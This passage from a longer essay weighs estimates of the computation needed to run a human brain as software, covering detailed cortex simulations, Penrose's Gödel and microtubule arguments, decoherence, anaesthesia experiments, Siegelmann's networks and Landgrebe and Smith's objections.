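| Spiking network | Firing of each cell and state of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in compartments of each cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolites | Also the concentrations of small molecules in each compartment | 10^25 |
| Proteins | Also the amounts of proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 |
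| Protein complexes | Also how proteins have joined together | 10^27 |
| Positions of complexes | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | Random behaviour of individual molecules | 10^43 |

The list ends with quantum interactions within and between molecules, which would take even more computation to simulate. Each added particle can double the computation an ordinary computer needs to track a quantum state exactly.

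Going from a spiking network to electrophysiology multiplies the required computation by 10,000. A point neuron has one voltage to update, while a compartment model divides the cell into many short segments, each with its own voltage and channels. It also has to calculate the current between neighbouring segments, usually in shorter time steps. Dettmers's total and that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders both fall between the spiking-network and electrophysiology levels, so reaching them doesn't require molecular simulation. Adding small molecules multiplies the computation by another 1,000. The largest increase, a factor of 10^13, comes from tracking individual molecules instead of concentrations.

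Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected the right level of detail to lie between spiking networks and metabolites. Simulating metabolites would take ten million times as much computation as simulating spiking networks. The table lists the computation each level would require, but it contains no evidence about which level is necessary.

### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

Neuroscientists can now simulate a whole cortex with neurons divided into compartments, which provides a check on the roadmap's arithmetic. In November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. It has 9 to 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute,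 the Seattle research organisation that supplied the biological data, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron is modelled as a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments.

One second of simulated activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. Arkhipov considers that fast, since simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time even when they are much smaller. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a detailed model of the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, which is more than 800 times slower than real time.

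A simple calculation scales the Fugaku result up to a human brain. The machine's peak speed is about 4×10^17 FLOP/s, so 32 seconds of its time could supply 1.3×10^19 operations. Dividing by 9 million neurons and multiplying by 86 billion gives

(4×10^17 × 32) ÷ (9×10^6) × (8.6×10^10) ≈ 10^23 FLOP/s.

This is a hundred million times Carlsmith's central figure and ten times the roadmap's estimate for electrophysiology. However, it is an upper figure for one way of simulating neurons, because it counts every operation the computer could have done. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a newer brain simulator, estimates that the simulation actually ran at about 7×10^15 FLOP/s, less than 2% of Fugaku's peak. The same calculation with this rate instead of the peak gives about 2×10^21 FLOP/s.

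The scaling also assumes that a human neuron needs as many compartments as a mouse neuron. Large cells in the human cortex would probably need more, whereas the granule cells that make up most of the human brain's neurons would need far fewer. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The figure of 10^23 operations per second exceeds the Landauer limit for the brain, whose energy supply allows roughly 7×10^21 bit erasures per second. This breaks no law of physics, because Fugaku has a much larger power supply. But if the brain had to erase even one bit for each of those operations, it would need more than ten times the energy it has. So either most of the operations reproduce physical detail that contributes nothing to thought, or the brain gets useful work from processes that erase hardly any information. The first explanation seems more likely, given how much energy brain tissue uses per signal.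 The argument applies only to the peak-speed figure, because the other figure, 2×10^21, is below the limit.

### What the simulation leaves out

The model is far from a complete cortex. Arkhipov noted that its connections don't change with experience, and that it lacks neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole groups of cells respond) and detailed sensory input. He warned that a model can run successfully and still be inaccurate or incomplete. Adding the missing processes would raise the cost further, and he thinks most of them require data that nobody has yet collected.

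The neurons are also simpler than "hundreds of compartments" may suggest. Neulite's *Publication* page, from the developers of the simulation software, identifies them as "perisomatic" models. To build this type, according to the Allen Institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons*, modellers put the ion channels at the cell body and adjust them until the cell responds correctly to a steady current of one strength. Dettmers based his argument on dendritic spikes, which need voltage-sensitive channels in the dendrites. A model without those channels carries signals along its dendrites but cannot produce the spikes.

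This weakens the simulation as evidence for his view. It uses hundreds of compartments per cell but captures little of the dendritic computation that might justify them. When branches only pass voltage along, a program can often approximate their combined effect with far fewer calculations. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the software also sets the exact position of each synapse at random and accepts only constant currents as outside input. The simulated cortex doesn't perform any task, such as seeing, deciding or remembering, so nobody can test whether removing a detail impairs performance.

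Arkhipov nevertheless expects larger models soon. He told GeekWire that the results suggest Fugaku's hardware could hold a model of a whole macaque brain, which has 6 billion neurons. He added that making such models realistic would require much more experimental work.

### Thagard's argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks energy requirements also undermine substrate independence, the principle that thinking doesn't depend on the kind of material that does it. Many supporters of the premise take this principle for granted. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), he argues that all information processing in the real world takes energy, and that the amount depends on the material. An abstract description of a computation can leave this out, but in practice animals have to find food to power their brains and engineers have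 to pay for electricity. Thagard concludes that substrate independence gives little support to claims about what artificial intelligence can feasibly do.

His argument doesn't give a figure in FLOP/s, but the Fugaku simulation allows a rough estimate of the energy needed. The machine draws about 30 megawatts, so it uses roughly 10^9 joules in 32 seconds. If energy use scales with the number of neurons, simulating a human brain this way in real time would take about 9×10^12 watts, more than twice the average output of all the world's power stations.

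Nobody could afford that much energy, but the amount needed depends on the program as well as the hardware. A program that did the same job on the same chips with fewer operations would use less energy. Thinking doesn't have to run on the brain's 20 watts either, since a data centre's power supply isn't limited by what an animal can eat. Thagard's premises therefore support doubts about whether the computation is affordable, but they leave open whether it is possible at bounded cost, because even a very large cost is finite.

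### Human-sized networks of simpler neurons

Simulations with point neurons have already included as many neurons as the human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The model ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, and about 119 times slower at 30 times a second. It had around 560 synapses per neuron, less than half the lowest common estimate for a real brain.

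These speeds are relevant to Carlsmith's estimate, which counts no work at a synapse until a spike arrives. Firing rates rose more than fourfold between the slowest and fastest cases, but computing time less than doubled. Much of that time must have gone on work that the program does whether or not neurons fire. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which covers the same simulation, this work includes updating the neurons and exchanging spikes between processors every millisecond.

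The most recent work at Jülich, a German research centre, aims for a network that also keeps a record of every synapse. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimate that the JUPITER supercomputer there could hold 2×10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, about the size of the human cortex. This figure is an extrapolation, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had shown such a network could run on JUPITER. The largest network the team ran in the paper had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To estimate the requirements of larger networks, the researchers had four GPUs build their shares of a network without building the rest, and measured the memory and time this took. No neurons fired in those tests. The large networks were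 also wired at random.

A smaller model in the same paper can be roughly compared with the mouse cortex simulation. It represents 32 areas of a macaque's cortex, most of them visual, with 4.1 million point neurons and 24 billion synapses, nearly as many synapses as the mouse simulation. On 32 V100 GPUs, it ran about 15 times slower than real time. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, those GPUs could have done about 5×10^16 operations per simulated second, compared with 1.3×10^19 for the mouse simulation on Fugaku. The machines and programs are too different for a precise ratio, but simulating detailed neurons seems to have taken a few hundred times more computation for about the same number of synapses.

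Scaling the macaque model to 86 billion neurons, again using peak speed, gives about 10^21 FLOP/s. That is ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, although the model has only the simple neurons he has in mind. Most of the difference probably comes from idle arithmetic units. Golosio and colleagues explain that the main bottleneck in large networks of point neurons is moving spikes between parts of the machine. A calculation based on peak speed can therefore greatly overstate the computation that even a simple model needs, which is another reason not to take 10^23 as the amount of computation in a brain.

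Someone running the model would still have to buy the idle chips, though. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, and these simulations show how much that assumption can understate the price of running a model on existing machines. In 2015, Dettmers made a similar complaint about supercomputer rankings. He wrote that the speeds in the rankings come from a benchmark of dense arithmetic, while practical programs often spend their time waiting for data. So part of the case for higher costs still holds even if neurons turn out to be simple.

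### Which details can go

The main reply to the high estimates is that simulating a mechanism takes more computation than doing its job, as in Byrnes's example of the pocket calculator. Dettmers discusses a version he associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A full description of how a bird flies is extremely complex, and every detail in it matters, but engineers built aeroplanes from a much simpler account of how air flows around a wing.

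Dettmers agrees that artificial intelligence won't require a copy of every detail, but asks, "Where do we draw the line?" Aircraft designers knew what a wing was for and could measure lift. For most brain circuits, nobody has an equally clear account of the function, so nobody can tell which parts of the mechanism are incidental. This is a good reason not to be confident that the models that need little compute are enough. It doesn't support a high estimate of the compute needed, because not knowing which details matter is equally compatible with a low one.

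He also expects little waste because brain tissue needs so much energy that an animal has almost exactly as many neurons as its diet can support. Evolution should therefore have made those neurons process information as efficiently as possible. But evolution favoured brains that needed less food, and those brains were built from cells that must also grow, repair themselves and send signals slowly over long distances. A design that is close to optimal under those conditions may still be wasteful to imitate on a chip. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this when they say that AGI might need much less computation than a brain.

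Neuroscientists who build detailed simulations also look for ways to run them with less computation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* concludes that models which follow every spike are too slow to rerun with many different settings or to fit to individual people. It recommends simpler models that keep enough biology to connect a drug's effect on receptors with the activity of the whole brain. A model could do this well enough for medical research without being able to think.

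Matching the brain's activity may also be too weak a test of how much detail a model needs. Dettmers complains that a typical brain simulation starts from random signals and counts as a success when its activity resembles recordings, though it contains no memories and recognises no objects. He concludes that such simulations are poor evidence about when machines will become intelligent. For the same reason, they are poor evidence that running a brain takes far more computation. To find out whether a task needs dendritic compartments, researchers would have to start with a model that performs the task, simplify its neurons, and check whether it still performs the task.

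## The view that no program could reproduce a brain

Some people think that no amount of computing power would be enough to reproduce a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding is not computable. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann proved that a network with infinitely precise connections could solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. If Penrose is right, or if brains contain networks like Siegelmann's, a brain cannot be run as software at any cost. Landgrebe and Smith object instead that nobody can obtain the model of the brain that a computer would have to run.

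### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, stated so exactly that a machine could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system S that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G, which contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore cannot prove G, which means G is true.

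In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result to argue that minds are not machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes his reasoning, which has five steps:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of a human mind.
2. The machine has a fixed set of operations and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce are the theorems of some formal system S.
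3. The machine cannot produce S's Gödel sentence.
4. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions, but that would create a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. The same happens if the engineer adds a rule that generates infinitely many Gödel sentences. Lucas therefore offered his argument as a method for refuting any particular machine proposed as a model of the mind.

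Penrose's early version uses computations instead of sentences. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), which is sympathetic to him, sets it out. Some computations stop and others run forever, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that a particular one will never stop. Suppose a procedure A contains every method they have for proving this and is sound, meaning it never gives a wrong verdict. Number all the computations that take a single number as input, and let A(*q*, *n*) stop only if it has established that computation *q* never stops on input *n*. A(*n*, *n*) takes a single number as input, so it is also on the list, say at position *k*. Then A(*k*, *k*) is the same process as computation *k* running on input *k*. If it stopped, it would have established that it never stops. Because A is sound, this cannot happen, so A(*k*, *k*) must run forever.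 We have just worked this out, but A can never establish it, so Penrose concludes that A does not contain all our methods.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a new argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers summarised. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, the system that adds to F the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. But given the assumption, F′ describes my reasoning, so it should be able to prove whatever I can. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that F does not capture my reasoning. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) calls this the most sophisticated and promising argument of its kind, but traces such arguments to misinterpretations of Gödel's theorem.

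### Whether mathematicians can know that they are consistent

The standard objection is that a person must know that S is consistent to see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove that conditional statement too. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a mathematician's reasoning were such a system, the mathematician couldn't prove its consistency either, and would be in the same position as the machine. The philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas before Lucas published his paper.

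Lucas replied that people are not inconsistent in the relevant sense. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, but people don't believe everything, and when they notice a contradiction they usually give something up. However, an inconsistency could be so hard to find that nobody has used it to derive anything absurd. Lucas also pointed out that mathematicians can prove some systems consistent by reasoning from outside them, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary arithmetic. Such a proof relies on further assumptions, which also have to be consistent. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for all of their own reasoning, since the proof would have to come from outside it.

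In his *Foreword* (2012) to the collection *A Computable Universe*, Penrose answers that human errors are correctable. He is interested in the ideals against which mathematicians measure their work, rather than in their mistaken attempts. In *Shadows of the Mind* he claims soundness only for the statements mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true, not for their ordinary output. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague. He gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which nobody showed to be wrong until 1890. A mathematician in 1885 might well have called it unassailable.

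Chalmers goes further and argues that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that F captures human reasoning. If he is right, the contradiction in Penrose's new argument is no reason to reject that assumption.

Allowing reasoners to correct their mistakes may not help Penrose either. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) considers the statements on which reasoners eventually settle when they can change their minds. A form of Gödel's theorem still applies to those statements if a computation produces them. The paper concludes that someone who believes human reasoning is computable should accept an absolute limit on what it can establish. Gödel left this possibility open in a 1951 lecture, where he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely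 unsolvable. Lucas thinks Gödel privately rejected the second option, but Gödel's theorems don't rule it out.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that the system describing a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. We might then be machines that cannot understand their own specification. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help. But this only shows that writing down the sentence might be possible in principle, and Lucas's argument needs someone to see that the sentence is true.

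Even without these objections, the argument would exclude fewer programs than it seems to. It applies only to a machine whose arithmetical output is consistent. A program could guess, follow analogies, accept a false proof and later withdraw it, as the mathematicians of the 1880s did. Such a program could accept Gödel sentences on the same grounds as people do. The premise also concerns tasks that people finish in a limited time. As the philosopher David Boyer noted, everything a person ever says is finite, so some program could produce it, just as Aaronson's table could hold one side of a conversation. Lucas replied that the issue is what a living person could still do. That is a fair answer for a complete theory of the mind, but it doesn't identify any task with a deadline that a program must fail.

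### Collapses in microtubules

If human understanding is not computable, something in the brain must behave in a way that no program can reproduce. Penrose looks for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several alternatives such as two positions of the same particle. When someone measures the system, they find only one of them. Standard theory gives the probability of each result and treats the choice between them as random. Penrose proposes instead that a superposition collapses by itself once the alternatives differ enough in how their mass is arranged, and that this process includes a non-computable element. The time before collapse is

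*t* = *ħ* / *E*,

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements. More mass in superposition means a larger *E* and a faster collapse.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this could happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow cylinders about 25 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. Their walls are made of tubulin, a protein that can switch between shapes. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory of orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins enter a superposition together, carry out a quantum computation and then collapse, producing a moment of conscious experience.

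*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that Penrose and Hameroff first set the collapse time at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. This requires about 2×10^10 tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. In 2014 they changed the time to 10^-7 seconds, which is easier to achieve in warm tissue but requires about 10^15 tubulins. To connect such rapid events with perception, they suggested that microtubule vibrations of slightly different frequencies interfere and produce slower beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

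One of the theory's two claims is that quantum effects in microtubules contribute to thought. If these effects follow ordinary quantum mechanics, they could increase the computation needed to run a brain as software but wouldn't make it uncomputable, since quantum and classical machines compute the same functions. A classical simulation stores a number for every possible combination of the particles' states, so *n* particles with two states each need 2^*n* numbers. Fifty particles need about 10^15 numbers, and 300 need about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A classical program that had to do this for a brain would need an impossible amount of memory, but a quantum computer might avoid the problem.

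The other claim is that collapse involves something no algorithm can reproduce. Only this claim would refute computability, and it requires new physics. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubts that the Gödel argument supports the claim, even if the argument is sound. Chalmers thinks that anyone unconvinced by the Gödel argument has little reason to accept that physics is non-computable.

### How long a superposition could last

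Most of the dispute over Orch OR has been about whether superpositions in a brain last long enough to matter. A superposition lasts only until its surroundings carry away information about which alternative is the case. Physicists call this process decoherence. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) calculates how quickly decoherence would happen in a brain.

He began with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When it fires, roughly a million sodium ions cross a membrane about 10 nanometres thick, so the superposition puts each of them both inside and outside the cell. A collision with another ion or a water molecule reveals an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, so one collision destroys the superposition. With a million ions, this takes about 10^-20 seconds. If a neuron fired by moving only one ion, the superposition would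 still last only about 10^-14 seconds.

For microtubules, he considered an electrical disturbance, or kink, that travels along the tube and is in two places at once. The nearest ion outside the tube feels a different force from each position. The superposition then lasts approximately

τ ≈ *a*³√(*mkT*) / (*N g q*² *s*),

where *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* is its mass, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature, *N* is the number of elementary charges in the kink, *g* is the constant in Coulomb's law of electrical force, *q* is the elementary charge and *s* is the distance between the two positions. Tegmark used about a thousand charges and a separation of at least the tube's diameter, 24 nanometres, and got 10^-13 seconds. The neural events relevant to thought take 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds, so he concluded that the brain is a classical system by a margin of at least ten orders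 of magnitude.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agree that neurons cannot stay in a superposition of firing and not firing, but say that Orch OR doesn't need them to. They object that Tegmark's kink does not appear in their theory, which concerns tubulin proteins in superpositions of different shapes. The two shapes need to differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, ten million times less than the separation Tegmark used. His formula divides by this separation, *s*, so this change alone makes the calculated time ten million times longer. They also treat tubulin as an electric dipole, with positive and negative ends, and allow for the surrounding material weakening electrical forces. With all their changes, the time rises to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds.

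They then speculate that energy from the cell's metabolism could keep the water near a microtubule ordered, much as a power supply lets a laser work at room temperature. They also speculate that a gel of actin, another structural protein, could extend the ordered region. They estimate that superpositions could then last 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds, long enough for the original version of Orch OR.

A further calculation, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, gives two more times for microtubules, depending on how they interact with their surroundings. The estimates differ enormously:

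| Source | What is in superposition | Estimated duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Neuron firing and not firing | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| Tegmark | Kink at two places on a microtubule | 10^-13 |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | Microtubule interacting with a dipole | 10^-16 |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | Microtubule interacting with an ion | 10^-9 |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin shapes | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
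| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin shapes, with ordered water and gel | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |

The objection that Tegmark analysed the wrong model is a good one, but the longer superposition times are not well supported. Hagan and colleagues point out that his formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, the opposite of what physicists observe. But their own figure of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds comes from a modified version of the same formula, with the same dependence on temperature, so if the formula is unreliable, their figure is too.

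Tegmark has a more general argument that doesn't depend on the details of microtubules. A quantum process has to influence neurons to affect thought, and it decoheres as soon as it influences them. A superposition is therefore very unlikely to extend across firing neurons. But the argument doesn't rule out a microtubule finishing a quantum computation and passing on the result as an ordinary signal.

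### Light from tryptophan

Experiments on purified microtubules give some direct evidence of quantum effects. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and then emits light. Ma and Wang describe an experiment in which energy absorbed by one tryptophan moved about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule in about 10^-8 seconds. They consider this hard to explain by random hopping between molecules. In another experiment, networks of tens of thousands of tryptophans showed superradiance, in which molecules emit light cooperatively, and gave off more of the absorbed energy as light.

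*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that anaesthetics shortened the distance the energy travelled, from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 with etomidate (a 15% reduction) and to 5.8 with isoflurane (12%). These results fit the prediction that anaesthetics disturb quantum processes in microtubules. However, the experimenters attributed them to a change in how the material around the tryptophans screens electrical forces, which could happen whether or not the process has any role in consciousness.

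Orch OR also requires quantum effects on a much larger scale. The energy moved less than the 8-nanometre length of one tubulin pair, whereas the 2014 version of the theory requires a superposition of about 10^15 tubulins. An excited state shared among a few neighbouring molecules is much easier to maintain, and ordinary quantum mechanics describes it.

### The rats that took longer to fall unconscious

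Orch OR also predicts that drugs that stabilise microtubules will make animals harder to anaesthetise. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight male rats. In repeated sessions, each rat breathed 4% isoflurane until it could no longer turn itself over when placed on its back, the usual sign of unconsciousness in such experiments. The researchers measured how long this took before and after injecting epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and enters the brain. The people doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

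After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight rats took longer. The difference was 1.9 standard deviations (*p* = 0.0016), which is very large by the usual conventions. When the researchers removed eight outlying sessions, the interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds.

The main weakness is that the sessions with epothilone B always came after the sessions without it. Rats can develop a tolerance to isoflurane, so their times might have risen anyway. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could add about 40 seconds, which would leave a smaller effect for epothilone B. They also tested four rats repeatedly over a longer period without epothilone B. Those rats took 69 seconds longer in late sessions than in early ones, the same as the difference attributed to epothilone B. After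 a break of 41 days, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats after the injection.

Untreated rats' times did not rise in every comparison, and the treated rats' times had been falling slightly before the drug. The drug may well have had an effect, but the experiment cannot show how large it was. A second group put through the same schedule, but injected with only saline and solvent, would have been a much better test.

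Ma and Wang say that a later study broadly replicated and extended the result in mice, using several drugs that affect microtubules. *Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 paper from the laboratory that did the rat experiment, calls this a dramatic confirmation and argues that Orch OR also explains why perception seems to come in discrete cycles. Evidence from people is weaker. Surgical patients who had received chemotherapy with related drugs needed more opioid painkillers and had a stronger blood-pressure response to incision, but Khan and colleagues note that these patients didn't need significantly more anaesthetic. Ma and Wang want independent laboratories to repeat the work with larger samples and plans registered in advance.

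If the effect holds up, it will suggest that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules. This would be an important finding about anaesthesia, but it wouldn't specifically support a quantum theory. The rat experiment didn't measure any quantum state. Microtubules also transport materials inside neurons and help connections change, so disrupting them could affect the brain in entirely classical ways.

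Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported a more direct link to neural signalling, finding that changing the resonant frequencies of microtubules in cultured neurons altered the cells' firing. Ma and Wang consider this important support for the idea that microtubule vibrations matter to neurons, but say that other laboratories still need to establish how reproducible it is and whether it meets the quantum conditions of Orch OR. If it held up on both points, a brain simulation would have to include more and so would need more computation, but the Gödel argument would still be the main reason to think that the process is non-computable.

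### Siegelmann's infinitely precise networks

Siegelmann's route beyond Turing machines needs no quantum mechanics. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007), in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, describe her model, a finite artificial neural network whose connections can form loops. The activity of each unit at the next time step is

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = σ(Σ *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + Σ *b*ᵢⱼ *u*ⱼ(*t*) + *c*ᵢ).

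Here *x* stands for the activity of the units, *u* for inputs, *a*, *b* and *c* for fixed weights, and σ for the function each unit applies to its total. What the network can compute depends on which numbers the weights can be. With whole-number weights, it can compute only what a machine with a fixed, finite memory can. With fractional weights, it can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Siegelmann proved that if the weights can be any real numbers, including those with endless, non-repeating decimals, the network can perform computations that no Turing machine can.

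The extra power comes from information already stored in the weights. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. But there is a real number whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program stops and 0 if it doesn't. A network with this number as a weight could read off the digits one by one and so solve a problem that no program can. Irrational weights alone are not enough, because a program can compute the digits of many irrational numbers, such as π. The logician Martin Davis pointed out that a network with weights of that kind is no more powerful than a Turing machine.

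The proof therefore assumes that a weight has infinitely many meaningful digits and that the network can use them. Reading the hundredth binary digit requires the weight and the calculations made with it to be accurate to about one part in 10^30, and each further digit requires twice the accuracy. If the network can use only a fixed number of digits, ordinary fractions could replace its weights, and a Turing machine can simulate it. Noise in a real network limits how many digits it can use, and there are theorems about how much computing power remains.

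Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz acknowledge that noise and limited range restrict the precision of analog hardware, and that most experts think nobody could build such a network. They still consider it hard to rule out that nature already contains one. Hagan and colleagues also think the brain does something non-computable, but they doubt that synapses could do it this way, because neurons release their chemical signals in discrete packets.

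To do better than a program, a brain would also need weights whose digits encode answers to problems no program can solve. A weight chosen at random would almost certainly be uncomputable, but its digits would be noise, and a program with a source of random numbers could use noise just as well. Neither evolution nor learning offers an obvious way to give a brain the weights it would need. The theorem is correct, but it gives us no reason to think that brains are such machines.

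### Models that nobody can obtain

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University known for his work on connecting brains to machines, says in Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable*, "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." These are two separate claims, because a brain could follow computable laws even if engineers never learned enough about it to write the program. His experience with brains gives his opinion some weight on the engineering question, but computability is a question about mathematics and physics.

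In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that human-level artificial intelligence is mathematically impossible. In their October 2026 paper, they add that "we do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". They deny that anyone can obtain its equations, parameters and starting conditions. As strict materialists, they don't think the mind involves anything non-physical.

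They argue that the brain belongs to a class of complex systems that mathematics can describe only partially. Such systems exchange energy with their surroundings, evolve, respond differently in different contexts, and have no fixed set of possible states. In particular, these systems are non-ergodic, which means that following one case, however long, doesn't give the same average as looking at many cases at once, and what happens next can depend on the system's whole history.

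They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while a typical player has about 50 pence left. Someone who used the average to predict one player's future would be badly wrong.

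Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A trained network can be expected to work well only in situations that resemble its training data. They think human behaviour and its surroundings change too much for any past sample to represent the future. They also reject an appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, and it applies only if there is a stable function to approximate.

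These are real limits on what we can infer from mathematical theorems, but they don't show that no program could reproduce a brain. Some non-ergodic processes, such as Peters's game, are easy to compute. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the game is much simpler than a real complex system, but then non-ergodicity alone can't be what makes such a system hard to compute. The atmosphere is also complex and far from equilibrium, yet weather models give useful forecasts for several days. A program that behaves like a brain needs to respond to events as they happen and keep learning from them, but it doesn't need to predict its environment indefinitely.

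Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to such events without preparation. The human brain has this ability, although it too has learned only from the past and has no complete mathematical model of the world. They need to explain why a physical organ can have this ability while a program cannot. They answer that nobody can model the organ well enough, so their argument depends on how much detail a model of the brain needs.

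They say that a quantum description of a brain would require the initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, as well as the brain's exchanges with its environment. Nobody could measure all that, but the measurement would be necessary only if no coarser description worked and the aim were to copy one particular brain exactly. Matching human performance on tasks doesn't require an exact copy.

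Landgrebe and Smith also reply that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't forecast an open environment. This is true, but the premise only requires the simulation to behave as its original would have. Their case is stronger against engineers who hope a machine can learn all human behaviour from a fixed set of past examples. They accept that language models are useful partial models and retain some measurable ability on tests designed to exclude memorised answers. They predict that tests with continually renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with what was absent from their training, so at least this part of their argument can be checked.

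## The view that brain data cannot settle the question

People cite facts about neurons to argue that running a brain as software would take little computation, that it would take a lot, or that it is impossible. There is a good case that such facts cannot settle which of them is right. Researchers can record only a finite number of the things a brain does, whereas the premise that it can be run as software covers everything it could do. Experiments can also show that a given amount of computation is enough for a task, but they can hardly ever show that less would be too little.

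### Any finite record fits some program

A record of every signal that entered or left a person's brain over a lifetime would be finite, so a program could reproduce it from a lookup table like Aaronson's. The record therefore couldn't prove that the brain does anything non-computable. It also couldn't prove that everything the brain does is computable, because infinitely many functions agree with the record and differ only on inputs the person never received, and most of those functions are non-computable.

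Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, consider a sealed box that supposedly solves a problem no Turing machine can solve. We can trust an ordinary computer because its workings are known, so someone can prove what its program will do for every input. With a sealed box, testers would have to infer a property of infinitely many inputs and outputs from a finite set of trials. Martin Davis makes a similar point in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*. He credits the argument to the logician Dana Scott, according to a mailing-list post, *The Myth of Hypercomputation*.

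The box couldn't get around this by supplying a proof with each answer. If there were a computable limit on the length of the proofs, an ordinary program could check every candidate proof up to that length and so solve the problem itself, which contradicts the assumption that no program can. Testers could still catch a fraud by asking questions whose answers they had already proved. If the box answered all of them correctly, and took no longer when the known proofs were long, Leitsch and colleagues would count this as a sign that it works differently from a program that searches for proofs. They wouldn't count it as verification.

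The same difficulty affects claims about a machine's running time. Whether it stays within some fixed power of the problem's size depends on how the machine handles problems of every size. A finite number of tests cannot settle this unless the testers already know something about the limit, such as the largest power involved.

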